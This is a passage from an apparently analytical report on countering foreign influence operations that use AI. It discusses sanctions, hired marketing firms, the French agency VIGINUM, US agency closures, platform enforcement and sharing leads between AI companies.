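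Action against hired firms could stop several campaigns at once, because one firm may serve many clients. But it is hard to find out who hired whom. In Romania, a supposedly South African company called FA Agency emailed influencers offering 1,000 euros for a video supporting Georgescu. *Le Monde* found that it was a front for the Polish branch of an online casino marketing company. VIGINUM then traced shared servers and addresses to Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising agency whose director had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. Neither investigation identified the client. A government that had sanctioned the first company in the chain might have punished a contractor that knew nothing about the campaign.

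Sanctions have not stopped Storm-1516. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise at the end of 2024, but the operation's false stories still drew large audiences in 2025. The operation might have grown faster without sanctions, but a Moscow organization with state support has little need for American banks. Sanctions probably threaten commercial firms such as LKM or IntelEye more, because they need ordinary customers and payment services.

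Enforcement against state broadcasters is harder still. The European Union has banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states since 2022, which directly reduces their audience there. But the EU has no power over Radio Lengo Songo in Bangui, and the Central African government has no reason to close a station that supports it. An alternative is to fund competitors. Fondation Hirondelle's Radio Ndeke Luka already had far more listeners than the Russian station, though it built that audience over many years and not in response to AI.

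Warning editors takes little effort by comparison. The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines relied on only about a dozen outlets, so one message to their editors could have protected most of its readers. An editor who insists on a video call with each new contributor might not have needed the warning, though deepfakes make that check less reliable. Small outlets often publish free articles because they have little money to produce their own, so some will not check contributors even after a warning. Another problem is that some outlets run planted stories for money.

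Influencers and the marketplaces that hire them need similar warnings. VIGINUM has issued one to French creators and asked influencer marketplaces to plan for covert political customers. In the Romanian case, FameUp handled the payments and scripts, so it was well placed to ask who the advertiser was before anyone posted a video.

### Government units

Governments can combine evidence that no company has, including intercepted messages, bank records and testimony. Their attributions also carry more weight, although the changing accounts of the Romanian campaign are a reason to treat them with caution.

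France has kept investing in this work. VIGINUM, created in 2021, publishes detailed reports based on publicly accessible content. Its investigators helped show that Stop News had faked its British partnerships, a deception OpenAI had missed. In February 2026, the government published a national strategy against foreign information manipulation, which was discussed at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. VIGINUM's head has also proposed a European center to coordinate national efforts, according to Agence Europe's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European ‘centre of excellence’*. But VIGINUM's report on Romania appeared ten weeks after the first round of the election, so it was more useful for the next election.

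The United States instead cut back its government work against foreign influence operations in 2025. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with social media companies. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation and accused it of censoring Americans. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that the Foreign Malign Influence Center would lose its separate role.

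People who share Rubio's concern see the closures as a protection for political speech. The US government can still identify foreign campaigns, since its officials attributed several AI-run networks to China and Iran in 2026. But companies now have fewer dedicated offices to exchange leads with. The closures make the companies' own work more valuable if nobody replaces the lost units. They also make it less effective, because a company can ban the accounts in a foreign agency's network but cannot arrest or sanction anyone.

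### Where to spend the next dollar

The case for spending on detection by AI companies is strongest at those that have done the least so far. A company's first few investigators can find operators who make obvious mistakes, such as the staff who asked ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Investigators at AI companies can also connect accounts on several platforms to one customer, sometimes before a campaign goes live. But later investigators will probably find less, and more of the remaining operators will be using models that no company monitors.

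Platforms have a stronger claim to funding when the aim is to reduce reach. An operator who switches to an open-weight model still needs accounts on TikTok or X, so those platforms can still act against the operator. Platforms can also limit fake engagement whether a person or a model wrote the comments. But more money will not help much if a platform fails to act on information it already has. TikTok had a complaint about illegal election material four days before the Romanian vote. Six users reported the fake Haifa video on Facebook, but nobody reviewed it. X paid some of the people who posted war fakes. In those cases, faster review or a change in the payment rules would probably have achieved more than another investigator.

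Sharing leads takes the least effort of these options because, as in the base-rate example, a lead can turn a search through a billion users into a search through a thousand. OpenAI's tips led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer and helped Meta uncover more of the Burke Institute operation. No company had to give another access to all its users' conversations. Assigning a few people to send, check and follow up leads could therefore be a better use of staff than having the same number search one company's records alone.

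Shared leads can't replace monitoring at the model, because someone still has to do the original detection, and they don't help if the recipient ignores them. They can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly identifies a group of exiles as a foreign network and three other companies act without checking, the group could lose its chatbot, social media accounts and audience in the same week. Companies should send the evidence along with the name and let each recipient reach its own decision. This takes longer than copying a blocklist, but the recipient only has to check a handful of accounts rather than a million.
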